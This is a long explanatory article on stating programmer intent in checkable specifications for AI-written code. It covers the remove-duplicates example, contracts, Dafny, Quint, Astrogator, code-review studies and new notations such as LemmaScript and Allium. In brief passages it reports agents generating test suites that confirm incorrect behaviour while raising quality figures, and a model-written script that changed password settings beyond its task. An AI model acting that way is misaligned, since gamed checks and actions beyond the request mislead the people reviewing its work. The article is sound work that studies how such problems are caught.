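# Stating programmer intent in high-level specification languages for AI-generated code

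## What is the difference between intent, specification and code?

High-level specification languages are notations for stating what a program must do without saying how. Programmers used them for decades on handwritten code, and they have found a new use since large language models (LLMs) began to write code from requests in English. These requests are usually short and ambiguous. The model writes code for one interpretation, and the person who asked may never look closely at the result. If that person also states in an exact notation what a correct result is, the model has a target to write for and a machine can check the code against the statement.

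*Intent* here means the set of program behaviours the user would accept, which only the user fully knows. A *specification* states what a program must do without saying how, and the *implementation* is the code that does it. For example, if a user wants a list of names in alphabetical order, the specification might be that no name in the output comes alphabetically after the next one, and that the output contains the same names as the input, each the same number of times. Dozens of sorting procedures would satisfy this specification.

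A specification is *checkable* if a machine can test or prove code against it. "The list should look tidy" is a specification of a sort, but no machine can check it. Much of what programmers now write for AI tools can't be checked by machine either. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) points out that GitHub's Spec Kit organises AI coding around requirements in ordinary English, which make work easier to trace but can't be verified by a machine.

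The *intent gap* is the difference between what the user meant and what the program does. It can open when the user puts the intent into words, and again when those words are turned into code. *Beyond Code* (Burns, Elbaum and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report published by the Computing Community Consortium, describes natural language as a lossy medium for intent. Unstated constraints are lost at each conversion, and nothing shows where the losses occurred.

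### Correctness as membership of a set

*Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu et al., 2025) expresses the distinction in set notation. The paper describes Astrogator, a checker for AI-written scripts that configure computers. T is the set of all programs that can be written in the language the model is using, and the user's intent is U, the subset of T that the user would accept. A program p is correct if and only if it is in U.

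U is a set and not a single program because there are usually many ways to get the same thing done, and because users tolerate some behaviour they did not need. Councilman and colleagues give the case of someone who wants to copy a code repository using the tool git, on a machine that already has git. A script that installs git again does needless work, but no harm, so it belongs to U as well. (Counting programs here instead of behaviours makes little difference, since a program gets into U by what it does when it runs.)

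A specification s picks out a set of programs too, namely those that satisfy it. The notation for this set is ⟦s⟧. Comparing ⟦s⟧ with U gives the two ways in which a specification can be wrong:

- s is *too strict* if U ⊈ ⟦s⟧, meaning that U is not contained in ⟦s⟧. Some program the user would accept fails the specification.
- s is *too weak* if ⟦s⟧ ⊈ U. Some program that satisfies the specification is one the user would reject.

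A specification with neither fault has ⟦s⟧ = U. One specification can easily have both.

A specification that is too weak is harder to notice than one that is too strict. An overly strict s rejects good code, which somebody is likely to notice because the work stops, but when s is too weak, bad code passes and nothing draws attention to it. A machine can establish at most that p ∈ ⟦s⟧. This guarantees p ∈ U only if ⟦s⟧ lies inside U, and a specification that is too weak doesn't meet that condition.

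A postcondition is a condition that must hold of a function's result whenever the caller has used the function properly. The weakest postcondition is "true", which every implementation satisfies, so ⟦true⟧ is all of T. *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to explain why correctness alone is a poor measure of a postcondition. The strongest postcondition is one that contradicts itself, because it rejects every program that returns anything.

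(The vocabulary in this field is a nuisance. Lahiri writes "sound" for a specification that is not too strict and "complete" for one that is not too weak; Endres and colleagues write "correct" for the first. So a "sound" or even a "correct" specification, in these papers, may still let wrong code through.)

Councilman and colleagues expect only one of the two faults: a specification may be too weak, but never too strict. They assume that the user's description is good and that an ideal translator turns it into s. Under these assumptions, ⟦s⟧ contains U, because the user leaves some wishes out of the description. Their example is the request "create a file at /some/path", which omits the file's contents, owner, group and access mode. A script that creates an empty file owned by the administrator satisfies the request, but the user may have wanted something quite different.

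In one test, the task was to lock one user's password. A model wrote a script that did this by editing the file where Linux stores hashed passwords. The script also changed settings for when the user would have to reset the password, which was not part of the task, and a mistake in editing that file can seriously damage the machine. The script still satisfies a specification that covers only the lock.

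That argument depends on the translator being ideal, though. A real translator, human or machine, can choose the wrong reading of an ambiguous sentence and write a specification that rejects code the user wanted.

Without a specification, it is hard to test whether a program p belongs to U, because U exists only in the user's head. In the setting that Councilman and colleagues consider, the user does not know the programming language either, so they cannot judge p by reading it. Even if the user could describe U perfectly, Councilman and colleagues note that U need not be decidable, meaning that there may be no algorithm that answers yes or no for every program in finite time. Even the ordinary requirement that a program finish on every input defines an undecidable set in any general-purpose language.

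The user can check p by looking at single runs. Rejecting one output shows that p is outside U, but approving an output shows only that p is acceptable on that input, so when the possible inputs are unlimited, no number of approvals can establish that p ∈ U. The specification is hard to check for the same reason. A machine can compare code with the specification, but Lahiri writes that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user", where an oracle is a source of right answers. Researchers who want to score specifications automatically replace the user with a substitute, such as a set of tests or a program they trust, so the score is only as reliable as that substitute.

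### A worked example: "remove duplicates"

Lahiri's example is the request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For the list [1,2,3,2,4], this can mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1,2,3,4], or removing every number that occurs more than once, which gives [1,3,4].

According to Lahiri, a typical model answers with `list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))`. This line of Python builds a dictionary whose keys are the numbers in the list. A dictionary holds each key once, in order of first appearance, so turning the keys back into a list gives [1,2,3,4]. This result is right for the first user but wrong for the second, even though the code runs and reads well.

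For the second user Lahiri offers a postcondition of two lines, in which `numbers` is the input and `result` the output:

```python
# Line 1: everything in the result occurs exactly once in the input
assert all(numbers.count(x) == 1 for x in result)
# Line 2: nothing that occurs exactly once in the input is missing
assert all(x in result for x in numbers if numbers.count(x) == 1)
```

An `assert` stops the program with an error if the condition after it is false. Applied by hand to five possible outputs for [1,2,3,2,4], the two lines give this:

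| Output | Line 1 | Line 2 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1,3,4] | passes | passes | accepted |
| [1,2,3,4] | fails, since 2 occurs twice in the input | passes | rejected |
| [1,3] | passes | fails, since 4 is missing | rejected |
| [4,3,1] | passes | passes | accepted |
| [1,1,3,4] | passes | passes | accepted |

The second user would want the first three verdicts, but the last two are more awkward. Neither line constrains the order of the result, so the postcondition accepts the reversed list. It also accepts a result with a second 1, because `numbers.count(x)` counts occurrences in the input, not the output, so a function meant to remove duplicates could add one and still satisfy the postcondition.

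Whether this makes the postcondition too weak depends on what the user wants, but there is little doubt in this case. Endres and colleagues took the example from HumanEval, a widely used set of Python programming problems. The problem statement, reproduced on the evaluation site PANOPTES, includes an instruction to keep the remaining elements in their original order. Under that instruction, [4,3,1] is a wrong answer, but the published postcondition accepts it.

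The earlier version was even weaker. Endres and colleagues had GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, write the postconditions, and the one they present as matching the programmer's intent has only the first of the two lines. An empty output list satisfies it for any input, because an empty list contains nothing that could violate the condition. GPT-4's assertion for the other reading checks that the input and output have the same number of distinct values. For the input [1,2,3,2,4], the right answer [1,2,3,4] passes, but so do [5,6,7,8] and the unchanged input. Endres and colleagues present this assertion as the one with the wrong reading, but it would be a poor specification even for a user who meant that reading.

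Two more lines would close the holes in Lahiri's version:

```python
# Line 3: no value appears twice in the result
assert len(result) == len(set(result))
# Line 4: the result follows the order of the input
assert result == sorted(result, key=numbers.index)
```

Now exactly one output is acceptable for each input. If the user does not care about order, the fourth line makes the specification too strict, because it rejects a correct program that returns [4,3,1]. A shorter way to write the same specification is to assert that the result equals `[x for x in numbers if numbers.count(x) == 1]`. That one line is a full specification, but the expression is also a working implementation. On a task this small, there is little difference between stating what the program should do and stating how to do it, and a reviewer who can judge that expression could have judged the code.

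The ambiguity in the request is a more serious problem than any of these holes. Suppose the user wanted one copy of each number, but the translator chose the other reading. Every program this user would accept returns a list containing 2, and line 1 rules out every such list. ⟦s⟧ and U then have no member in common, so the specification is both too strict and too weak, and any code that meets it is wrong.

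### Testing, runtime checks and proof

Writing a specification is a separate task from checking code against it. Lahiri distinguishes checking methods by how many inputs they cover.

Testing runs the code on a finite number of chosen inputs. The `dict.fromkeys` version fails the test "[1,2,3,2,4] must give [1,3,4]". But this test is a very weak specification by itself, because a function that always returns [1,3,4] would pass.

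Assertions left inside the function act as runtime checks, which run on every call, in real use as well as in testing. They cover inputs that no tester thought of, but they can only report a fault when it occurs, and they take time. In line 2 above, Python reads through the whole list once for each element, so checking the function on a list of 100,000 numbers takes about ten billion comparisons, while the function itself needs only a fraction of a second.

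A verifier can prove that code meets its specification on every possible input without running it. Most verifiers translate the code and its specification into a logical formula that is true only for inputs on which the specification fails. They pass this formula to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values make a formula true. If none do, the code meets the specification on all inputs. Programmers usually have to write in a language designed for verification, such as Dafny or Verus, and supply much more detailed specifications than a pair of Python assertions. Even then, the verifier can fail to prove that correct code is correct, because no algorithm can settle every such question for general-purpose languages.

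All of these methods check whether p ∈ ⟦s⟧, either on a few inputs, on the inputs that occur in use, or on all inputs. A complete proof against Lahiri's two lines would succeed even for a function that returns its answer in reverse order.

### Why AI-written code makes the question pressing

Wrong and missing specifications are an old problem, and software teams have coped with it partly because colleagues read each other's code. In most companies, a programmer submits a change as a *pull request*, and another programmer reviews it before it joins the shared code. The reviewer often knows what the change is for and can notice if the program does something else. The review is an informal check that p ∈ U by someone with some idea of what U is.

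The best measurements of how AI affects that check come from a mid-sized business-software company, whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output of merged pull requests. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work. Compared with early 2025, the volume of pull requests had grown 3.1 times and the number of reviewers 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer had doubled. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68% over the study, and the share with any comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The median reviewer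 still produced roughly three reviews with comments a month, and about twice as many approvals without comments.

He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in code quality. The share of pull requests that reverse an earlier change did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures are coarse, as the researchers stress, and they miss outages, undiscovered defects and code that is hard to maintain. They are especially coarse for the intent gap, because developers reverse a change only after someone notices that it does the wrong thing. The company put no limit on spending for AI tools and pushed hard for their use, so He and colleagues treat their estimates as an upper bound, not an industry average.

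Reviewers at a much larger firm describe similar pressure. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a multinational software company and surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026, not all of whom were asked the same questions. Keeping up with the volume of reviews had become harder for 56% of respondents and easier for 22%. Most (71%) agreed that their reviewing had moved towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. Also, 56% agreed that they now put more effort into verifying that a change addresses the right problem, and 15% disagreed.

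Some of that effort goes into working out what the author wanted. In the survey, 49% of respondents said that authors who cannot explain or justify their own change had become more common, while 26% said they had become less common. One interviewee complained of code where "you don't really know whether this was the intent of the author", and said that when he asks, the answer is often no. Yet 47% said that descriptions lacking the needed context had become rarer, against 20% who said the opposite, perhaps because models now write the descriptions too. A fluent description of what the code does is not much help if nobody can say whether that behaviour was wanted. Respondents split evenly on whether missing author reasoning now hampers their reviews more often than before. The response rate was 9%, so the sample may lean towards people with something to say about reviewing.

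Studies of public repositories add to this, though their findings partly conflict. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a finding by Duma and colleagues that many AI-generated pull requests receive no review at all. It also cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-written code than on human-written code. A comparison by He and colleagues of pull requests by the same author in the same month found no extra rounds, though AI-written ones took about 20% longer from first human review to merging. It seems that AI-written code takes no less human review per change and that there is far more of it.

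Using AI to review code may not reduce the reviewing burden or close the intent gap. Most respondents to Newman and colleagues thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews, but those who used it had no less trouble keeping up. This may be because overloaded reviewers were the first to turn to AI. An AI reviewer that sees only the code and the English request is in the same position as the model that wrote the code, because "remove duplicates" doesn't specify which list the user wanted. Tests generated from the same code and request have the same defect. Burns and colleagues warn of agents that generate large test suites which raise the usual quality figures while confirming incorrect behaviour. A test derived from the `dict.fromkeys` line would confirm [1,2,3,4] even if the user wanted a different list.

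Burns and colleagues call human auditing impossible at this volume. That is a workshop's judgement rather than a measurement, and it overstates what happened at the company that He and colleagues studied, where people still looked at two thirds of the changes. Burns and colleagues recommend making specifications a central and lasting part of development, formal enough for a machine to check, and having models ask users about unstated assumptions. Whether this would reduce reviewers' work depends on the specification being shorter or plainer than the code it describes. The specification for "remove duplicates" was neither, since it took four lines of assertions to describe one line of Python, so any saving has to come from larger programs.

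## Which kinds of language can state intent?

The length of a specification and the range of people who can read it both depend on the notation. The main kinds are easiest to compare on one small requirement: a transfer between two accounts must never overdraw either account or change their total. Suppose a model has written this Python function for it, which takes two balances and an amount and returns the new balances:

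```python
def transfer(a, b, amount):
    if amount > a:
        return a, b                      # refuse: not enough money
    return a - amount, b + amount
```

### Examples and structured English

Input-output examples are the plainest form of specification:

```python
assert transfer(100, 50, 30) == (70, 80)
assert transfer(100, 50, 100) == (0, 150)
assert transfer(100, 50, 101) == (100, 50)
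```

Anyone who can add and subtract can read these lines, and a machine checks them by running the function. The function passes all three, but no example covers an amount of -60. For that input, the function returns (160, -10), which overdraws the receiving account. Someone who thinks of negative amounts can add a fourth line, but the list will still cover only the cases that someone thought of.

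For some tasks, it is hard to find a good example. Councilman and colleagues consider a script that should install numpy, a Python library. The obvious test, running `import numpy`, can pass even if the library isn't installed, because the command also succeeds when the current folder contains a file named numpy.py.

Structured English can state general rules. EARS (Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax), which engineers at Rolls-Royce published in 2009, is a small set of sentence patterns. A rule that always applies has the bare form "the system shall ...". Other rules open with a keyword: *when* for an event, *while* for a state the system is in, *if ... then* for something unwanted, and *where* for an optional feature. The transfer might come out like this:

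- The bank shall keep the balance of every account at or above zero.
- When a customer requests a transfer, the bank shall take the amount from the source account and add it to the destination account.
- If the amount is greater than the source balance, then the bank shall refuse the transfer and leave both balances unchanged.

A product manager can read this, and the first sentence rules out a balance of -10 for every possible input. But for a transfer of -60, the second sentence requires the bank to make the transfer, while the first forbids the resulting balance. The patterns make each sentence clear on its own but don't help anyone notice that two of them conflict, so without a tool, a person has to find the conflict by reading. A solver could find it if somebody translated the sentences into logic. *A field report of using Alloy with agent-based development*, a forum post by a programmer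 whose coding agents write all the specifications, points to a tool that analyses EARS requirements with an SMT solver.

Given-When-Then scenarios look similar but work differently:

```gherkin
Scenario: the amount exceeds the balance
  Given account A holds 100 and account B holds 50
  When the customer transfers 101 from A to B
  Then account A holds 100 and account B holds 50
```

This restates the third input-output example in words and leaves the same things open. Tools such as Cucumber can run it once a programmer has written code for each line. The machine runs only that code, while the business reader sees only the English, so a mistake in the code can make a scenario pass when it shouldn't. Both forms have become common in AI coding. Amazon's Kiro drafts requirements in EARS patterns, and GitHub's Spec Kit uses Given-When-Then scenarios.

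### Contracts

A contract states the rule itself in a form that a machine can check. At its simplest it is a wrapper around the function, in the same programming language:

```python
def checked_transfer(a, b, amount):
    assert a >= 0 and b >= 0             # precondition
    new_a, new_b = transfer(a, b, amount)
    assert new_a >= 0 and new_b >= 0     # neither account is overdrawn
    assert new_a + new_b == a + b        # the total is unchanged
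    return new_a, new_b
```

Any Python programmer can read the contract, and it covers every input. A call with -60 now stops with an error, but only when the call is run. An amount of -20 passes the check. The function returns (120, 30), so nobody is overdrawn and the total is still 150, but 20 has moved from the receiver to the sender. The contract matches the requirement, but the requirement is too weak because it omits the rule that money must move from the sender to the receiver.

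Dafny is a verification-aware language, which means that the contract is part of the program:

```dafny
class Account {
  var balance: int
}

method Transfer(a: Account, b: Account, amount: int)
  requires a != b
  requires a.balance >= 0 && b.balance >= 0
  requires 0 < amount <= a.balance
  modifies a, b
  ensures a.balance >= 0 && b.balance >= 0
  ensures a.balance + b.balance == old(a.balance + b.balance)
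{
  a.balance := a.balance - amount;
  b.balance := b.balance + amount;
}
```

The clauses between the method's name and the opening brace are the contract:

- `requires a != b` excludes a transfer from an account to itself.
- The second `requires` is the same precondition as in the Python wrapper.
- `requires 0 < amount <= a.balance` makes the caller responsible for the amount. The Python function had to refuse an excessive amount itself. In Dafny, the verifier rejects any calling code unless it can prove that the amount is in range.
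- `modifies a, b` permits the method to change these two accounts and no other, so everybody else's balance stays as it was.
- The first `ensures` is a postcondition: neither account is overdrawn afterwards.
- The second `ensures` keeps the total. `old(...)` stands for the value when the method started.

The proof succeeds because no combination of balances and amount satisfies every `requires` clause but violates an `ensures` clause. Without `0 < amount`, the SMT solver would find counterexamples like the -60 above, and the proof would fail.

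The proof also succeeds if the method has an empty body. A transfer that moves nothing overdraws nobody and leaves the total alone. So does one that moves the sender's entire balance whatever the amount. The original requirement lists two things that must not happen and never asks for the money to arrive. One more clause repairs this:

```dafny
  ensures a.balance == old(a.balance) - amount
```

With the total also fixed, only one pair of final balances is possible. Readers of such a contract need to know some logic and a little Dafny, but they can ignore the method's body. Being able to skip the body is more useful when the method is longer than two lines.

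### State models

A Dafny contract relates the balances before a call to the balances after it. It has no clause for the time in between, when the money has left one account but not reached the other. In a real bank, the two accounts may be in different databases, and a machine can crash between the two updates.

A state model describes a system as a set of variables and the steps that can change them. The best-known language for this is TLA+. Quint has the same underlying logic with a syntax closer to ordinary programming:

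```quint
module transfer {
  var a: int
  var b: int
  var transit: int          // money that has left a but not reached b

  action init = all { a' = 100, b' = 50, transit' = 0 }

  action debit = {
    nondet n = 1.to(100).oneOf()
    all { transit == 0, n <= a, a' = a - n, b' = b, transit' = n }
  }

  action credit = all {
    transit > 0, a' = a, b' = b + transit, transit' = 0
  }

  action step = any { debit, credit }

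  val noOverdraft = a >= 0 and b >= 0
  val totalKept = a + b == 150
}
```

A mark after a name, as in `a'`, means that variable's value after the step. The `debit` step can happen if no money is in transit and the sender can afford the amount `n`, which may be anything from 1 to 100. The last two lines are invariants, conditions that should hold in every state the system can reach.

A model checker explores the reachable states, of which this model has only 5,151. `noOverdraft` holds in all of them, but `totalKept` fails after one step, when a debit of 1 leaves the accounts holding 99 and 50. Whether this is a fault depends on whether the user counts money in transit as part of the total, a question that none of the other notations would have raised. If the user does count it, the invariant should be `a + b + transit == 150`, which holds in every state unless somebody adds a step for a crash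 that loses the money in transit.

The state model is separate from the bank's software, so a programmer or an AI model can write software that departs from it. The result also holds only for these opening balances, and checkers often limit the length of the histories they explore. Alloy, an older language in the same family, describes a system as a set of constraints, and its analyser searches for structures that satisfy them or for counterexamples to a claimed property. By default it explores histories of at most ten steps, so it would miss a fault that takes longer to appear.

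Of the forms that a machine can check, none catches everything. Three faulty versions of the transfer fare as follows:

| Fault | Three examples | Python contract | Dafny contract, first version | Quint model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts an amount of -60 | missed | caught when a call uses it | caught, since no verified caller can pass it | missed, since the model has no negative amounts |
| Never moves any money | caught | missed | missed | missed |
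| Crashes after taking the sender's money | missed | missed | missed | caught, if the model has a step for the crash |

Examples are the simplest form of specification and the only one that exposes a function that does nothing, which is a good reason to keep a few alongside any set of rules.

### Astrogator's query language

People without programming experience can follow the EARS sentences but probably not the Dafny contract. A machine can prove that code satisfies the contract, but not that it satisfies the sentences. Councilman and colleagues tried to get both advantages by restricting the language to one kind of job. Their checker, Astrogator, is for Ansible, which administrators use to configure many remote servers from one machine, the *controller*. An Ansible program, or *playbook*, is a list of tasks, each of which calls a ready-made module for an operation such as copying files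 or installing software.

Astrogator's specifications are *formal queries*. A query consists of short commands, each with a verb, a description of some object, and arguments. For a request to copy all files ending in .war from a folder on the remote machine to one on the controller, the query is:

```
copy files with glob="*.war" from remote /tmp to controller /backup
```

(`glob` is a pattern for file names.) Semicolons join several commands, and a command can have a condition:

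```
if os is Debian and reboot required then reboot
```

The words "remote" and "controller" make clear which machine each path is on. Councilman and colleagues point out that without them, "copy a file from /path/a to /path/b" could mean copying within the remote machine, from the controller to the remote machine, or from the remote machine to the controller. They meant copying within the remote machine, but all six models they prompted wrote code only for copying from the controller to the remote machine, possibly because Ansible's copy module does that by default.

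A user might approve a query and still be wrong about a technical detail, such as a package name, that they can't judge. The query therefore leaves these details out, and a knowledge base, which the researchers compiled by hand, supplies them. For example, the query contains only the words `install numpy`, and the knowledge base supplies the right package name for each operating system. On Debian, the package is named `python3-numpy`, and Python's own installer can't install it for the whole system. On Red Hat's system, that installer works, and so do several package names. The knowledge base also supplies other facts, such as the location of a user's configuration file.

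**The symbolic interpreter.** Astrogator translates the query and the playbook into one small internal language, which describes changes to the state of a machine. A state has attributes, which always have a value (the operating system, the owner of a file), and elements, which may or may not exist (a file, a user). The interpreter works through each program without a real machine or a known starting state. If the program reads an unknown value, the interpreter uses a symbol in its place. If the program tests whether a file exists and earlier steps don't determine the answer, the interpreter follows both branches and records the assumption made in each. It outputs a list of pairs, each containing assumptions about the starting state and the changes that follow from them.

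For every pair from the query, Astrogator looks for a pair from the playbook with compatible assumptions and all the required changes. A playbook that has no condition on the operating system can match a query about Debian, because it works on any operating system. But if the query has no such condition, a playbook that works only on Debian is not enough. Astrogator compares the changes each program makes, not the final states, because otherwise a playbook could satisfy "create a file" by assuming that the file was already there.

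Councilman and colleagues deliberately let the playbook assume or do more than the query mentions. Otherwise, users would have to think of every such point, such as whether to install git, and settle it in the query. Astrogator can instead list the extra assumptions and actions for the user to approve.

### How well Astrogator worked

Councilman and colleagues wrote 21 tasks, many taken from common questions on StackOverflow and the Ansible forum. Six models each produced ten Ansible playbooks per task, 1,260 in total, and the researchers ran almost all of them on virtual machines to check whether they were correct. Only 334 (26.5%) were, although GPT-4 got 51% of its playbooks right. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and all but GPT-4 are small, so current models would surely do better.

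Astrogator accepted 277 of the 334 correct playbooks (83%) and rejected 856 of the 926 incorrect ones (92%). The figures vary a lot between tasks:

| Task | Correct, accepted | Correct, rejected | Incorrect, accepted | Incorrect, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create a directory | 55 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Copy a file | 0 | 0 | 49 | 11 |
| Set an environment variable permanently | 5 | 22 | 0 | 33 |
| Install numpy on Debian and Red Hat systems | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
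| All 21 tasks | 277 | 57 | 70 | 856 |

The numpy row is the best evidence that the knowledge base is useful. Every playbook was wrong, often in ways that only someone who knows both systems' package managers would notice, and Astrogator rejected them all.

The errors on the copying task are embarrassing because they involve the same ambiguity that Councilman and colleagues use to argue for a formal language, which is whether to copy a file from the controller or within the remote machine. They wanted a copy within the remote machine, but their query contains neither "remote" nor "controller". Astrogator accepted playbooks that copied the file from the controller, because the target file exists at the end and would have the right contents if the controller held an identical file. This task accounts for 49 of the 70 wrong acceptances. On the other 20 tasks, Astrogator rejected nearly 98% of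 incorrect playbooks.

In 61 of the 70 wrong acceptances, the playbook would be correct under some assumption that was false on the test machines. Astrogator's output includes these assumptions, and a user might have rejected them, but the evaluation left out that step and counted every match as an acceptance. So the 92% is probably a low estimate for a careful user, but nobody has measured how careful users are. Councilman and colleagues wrote the queries themselves and report no test with users.

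Another seven playbooks did too much. For the query `if os is Debian and reboot required then reboot`, some playbooks rebooted the machine every time. When no reboot is required, the query specifies no change, so the matching step treats the reboot as an extra action and allows it. Most readers would take the sentence to mean that the machine should otherwise stay on. A query that reads like English can therefore have a weaker meaning than the same words have in English. Councilman and colleagues suggest that a condition could carry an implicit "otherwise do not".

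The wrong rejections have a different cause. In 39 of the 57 cases, the knowledge base or the translation of the query allowed only one answer where several were valid. For the environment variable, Astrogator accepted only the line `LC_ALL=C` and rejected `LC_ALL="C"`, which works equally well. Councilman and colleagues expected that a query could be too weak but never too strict, yet the query became too strict once the knowledge base had filled in the details. The other 18 playbooks used features that Astrogator doesn't support, half of them shell commands, which can run almost any program.

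If a better model wrote 90% of playbooks correctly and Astrogator's error rates stayed the same, about 99% of the playbooks it accepted would be correct, compared with 80% in the test. But about three in five of the playbooks it rejected would also be correct, and users might soon stop taking rejections seriously.

Astrogator covers only files, software packages and user accounts, and its knowledge base is small. Someone also has to describe each Ansible module to it by hand, because the official documentation gives important details only in prose and the modules' code is too complex to translate. An imprecise description can make Astrogator accept incorrect code or reject correct code.

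Councilman and colleagues doubt that the method would carry over to general-purpose languages such as C or Python, because it relies on a narrow field for the query language's concepts and the knowledge base's facts. A query language for everything that Python can do would either leave much of it out or include so much low-level detail that users could no longer check it. Proof is also harder in a general language. When a playbook loops over an unknown list, Astrogator uses one symbol for all the elements, which is good enough because loops in Ansible are simple. The researchers think that the internal language could work for shell scripts and some system-level C code, but each would still need its own query language and translator. The bank transfer can't be written in Astrogator's language, which has no word for a balance. Other fields have their own narrow languages, such as 3D for binary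 data formats.

### Notations built for AI-written code

Several new notations aim at wider use. Rågstad's *The Missing Piece of Agentic Development* gives a common reason for building them: most programming languages don't separate intent from implementation, so intent ends up scattered across comments, tickets and tests, and reviewers have to piece it together. Rågstad proposes a language called Lento. Another language, Aver, is designed for AI to write and people to review. LemmaScript, Allium and CodeSpeak take different approaches to the same problem, and almost all the evidence for these three comes from their makers.

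**LemmaScript** adds contracts to TypeScript, a language in wide use for web applications. The programmer writes them as comments that begin with `//@`. For a function that takes money out of an account and returns the new balance, the rule against overdrafts would be:

```typescript
//@ requires 0 < amount && amount <= balance
//@ ensures \result >= 0
```

According to Midspiral's *LemmaScript (Tech Preview)*, the tool translates the function and its comments into Dafny or into Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematical proofs. With Dafny, a person or an LLM then adds the proof steps to the translated file. The tool permits only additions to that file, so nobody can make a proof succeed by altering the translated code. Another command generates wrappers that check the `requires` lines at runtime when unverified code calls a verified function.

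Midspiral lists more than twenty case studies. One is a bill-splitter with a guarantee much like the transfer's: the shares add up exactly to the bill, and the settlement nets to zero even when people round their payments to whole dollars. Another is a booking app that can't overbook a slot. Its guarantee covers the booking logic but not sign-in, the user interface, storage or email.

Proof attempts can also reveal limits that nobody had written down. A scheduling app ranked meeting times by the score ("yes" + "if need be") × 1000 + "yes", where the last term should only break ties between times that suit equally many people. Midspiral's proof attempt showed that the tie-breaking fails when a time gets 1,000 or more "yes" votes.

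The proofs take more work than the two-line transfer suggests. For an AI agent's back end, Midspiral verified a function that puts tasks in a workable order and a much simpler check for empty results. The proof needed 23 helper lemmas and 115 loop invariants, which are conditions that must hold on every pass through a loop. A reviewer who trusts the verifier can read only the contract, but a person or a model still has to write the lemmas and invariants. Midspiral still calls LemmaScript a technical preview.

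**Allium**, from the software company JUXT, describes a system's behaviour as rules with a trigger, preconditions and results. In its style, the transfer might look like this:

```
rule TransferCompletes {
    when: TransferRequested(source, destination, amount)

    requires: amount > 0
    requires: source.balance >= amount

    ensures:
        source.balance = source.balance - amount
        destination.balance = destination.balance + amount
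}
```

This is probably the easiest of the formal versions to read, but its `ensures` lines are easy to misread. The balance on the left is the new one and the balance on the right is the old one, but the notation doesn't mark the difference. Dafny marks the old value with `old`, and Quint marks the new one with a prime after the name.

JUXT has the model write the rules during a conversation, and the user reviews them. The language at first had no compiler or runtime, so its meaning depended on its documentation and on how the model interpreted it. JUXT's *Allium* argues that rules are still better than ordinary prose documents because formal preconditions make conflicts visible. In prose, "users must be authenticated" can appear a few pages from "guest checkout is supported" without anyone noticing. The argument seems plausible, but without a tool to compare the preconditions, the model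 or the user still has to spot the conflict.

A later version, described in JUXT's *Allium v3*, has such a tool for a limited set of faults. The tool checks life cycles, such as a subscription that goes from trial to active to cancelled. It confirms that some rule produces each declared change of status and that no rule produces an undeclared one. A second command lists everything in the specification that needs a test, and the model writes these tests in the project's own language, so the code itself is still tested rather than proved correct.

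*From specification to stress test* (Garner, 2026), by JUXT's chief technology officer, is the most detailed account of Allium in use. It describes an inventory system that Claude built from 3,000 lines of Allium. The system had about 5,500 lines of Kotlin and 5,000 lines of tests, so the specification was more than half as long as the Kotlin code. Every request failed in the first load test because nothing connected the running copies of the system. Each component had been specified and built, but no component's specification covered when to make the connection.

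Garner's later crash tests used nearly the same rule as the transfer: stock can't fall below zero, and totals must balance when stock moves between warehouses. Three of the four crash scenarios passed immediately. The fourth, in which both copies crashed together, exposed a fault. A recovering copy reported its progress too early, and other copies skipped events they should have processed. The stock rule is simple, but finding the violation took a test with simulated crashes.

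Allium can also expose faults in existing prose. *Allium User Group 2026-08-05* (2026) reports that one user found 15 inconsistencies while turning documentation for the Java development kit into ten specifications. Users at the meeting also discussed a test rig for measuring whether changes to Allium make it better or worse.

**CodeSpeak** is at the other end of the range from LemmaScript. CodeSpeak's *Programming in plain English. At scale* describes it as a programming language with specifications in English, which coding agents translate into Python, JavaScript and other languages. It organises the English with modules and imports, and provides a way to turn an edit in the specification into an edit in the code. CodeSpeak's *Spec-Driven Code Evolution* starts from the premise that much code consists of details that "go without saying for humans" and that LLMs can now fill in. Its makers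 say a specification is typically a fifth to a tenth of the length of the generated code, and cite one 23-line change that produced 221 lines of code. They warn that CodeSpeak is an alpha version.

That reduction is far greater than Garner's, but some of it comes from leaving decisions to the model. In CodeSpeak, the specification for the transfer could be the original sentence verbatim. The coding agent would then decide whether to accept a transfer of -20 and whether money in transit counts towards the total.

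## How is an English request turned into a checkable specification?

Most people who can describe a bank transfer in English can't write a Dafny contract for it, so a model usually has to write the specification as well as the code. It can misread the request in either task. Methods for producing specifications differ mainly in whether and how they check for a misreading. Some don't check, while others use a few examples from the user, a second program or an existing tool.

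### Asking a model once

The simplest method is to give a model the English description of a function and ask for a postcondition. Endres and colleagues tried this in 2023 on the 164 Python problems in HumanEval, with an enlarged set of tests that averaged 775 per problem. They used two main prompts. The *base* prompt asked for a postcondition without further limits, and models tended to respond by trying to cover the whole function. The *simple* prompt asked for only one aspect of the function's behaviour. GPT-4 wrote ten postconditions per problem from the English alone, with these results:

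| Prompt | Postconditions that accepted every correct result | Problems with at least one such postcondition | Wrong programs that an average one of these caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 63% | 144 of 164 | 85% |
| Simple | 77% | 158 of 164 | 52% |

The ambitious postconditions were more often too strict, while the modest ones were more often too weak. Endres and colleagues sorted 900 of the modest ones by hand. Nearly half checked the type of the result, such as whether it was a whole number, and these caught only 27% of wrong programs on average. Only 18% required part of the result to equal a computed value, but these caught 89%.

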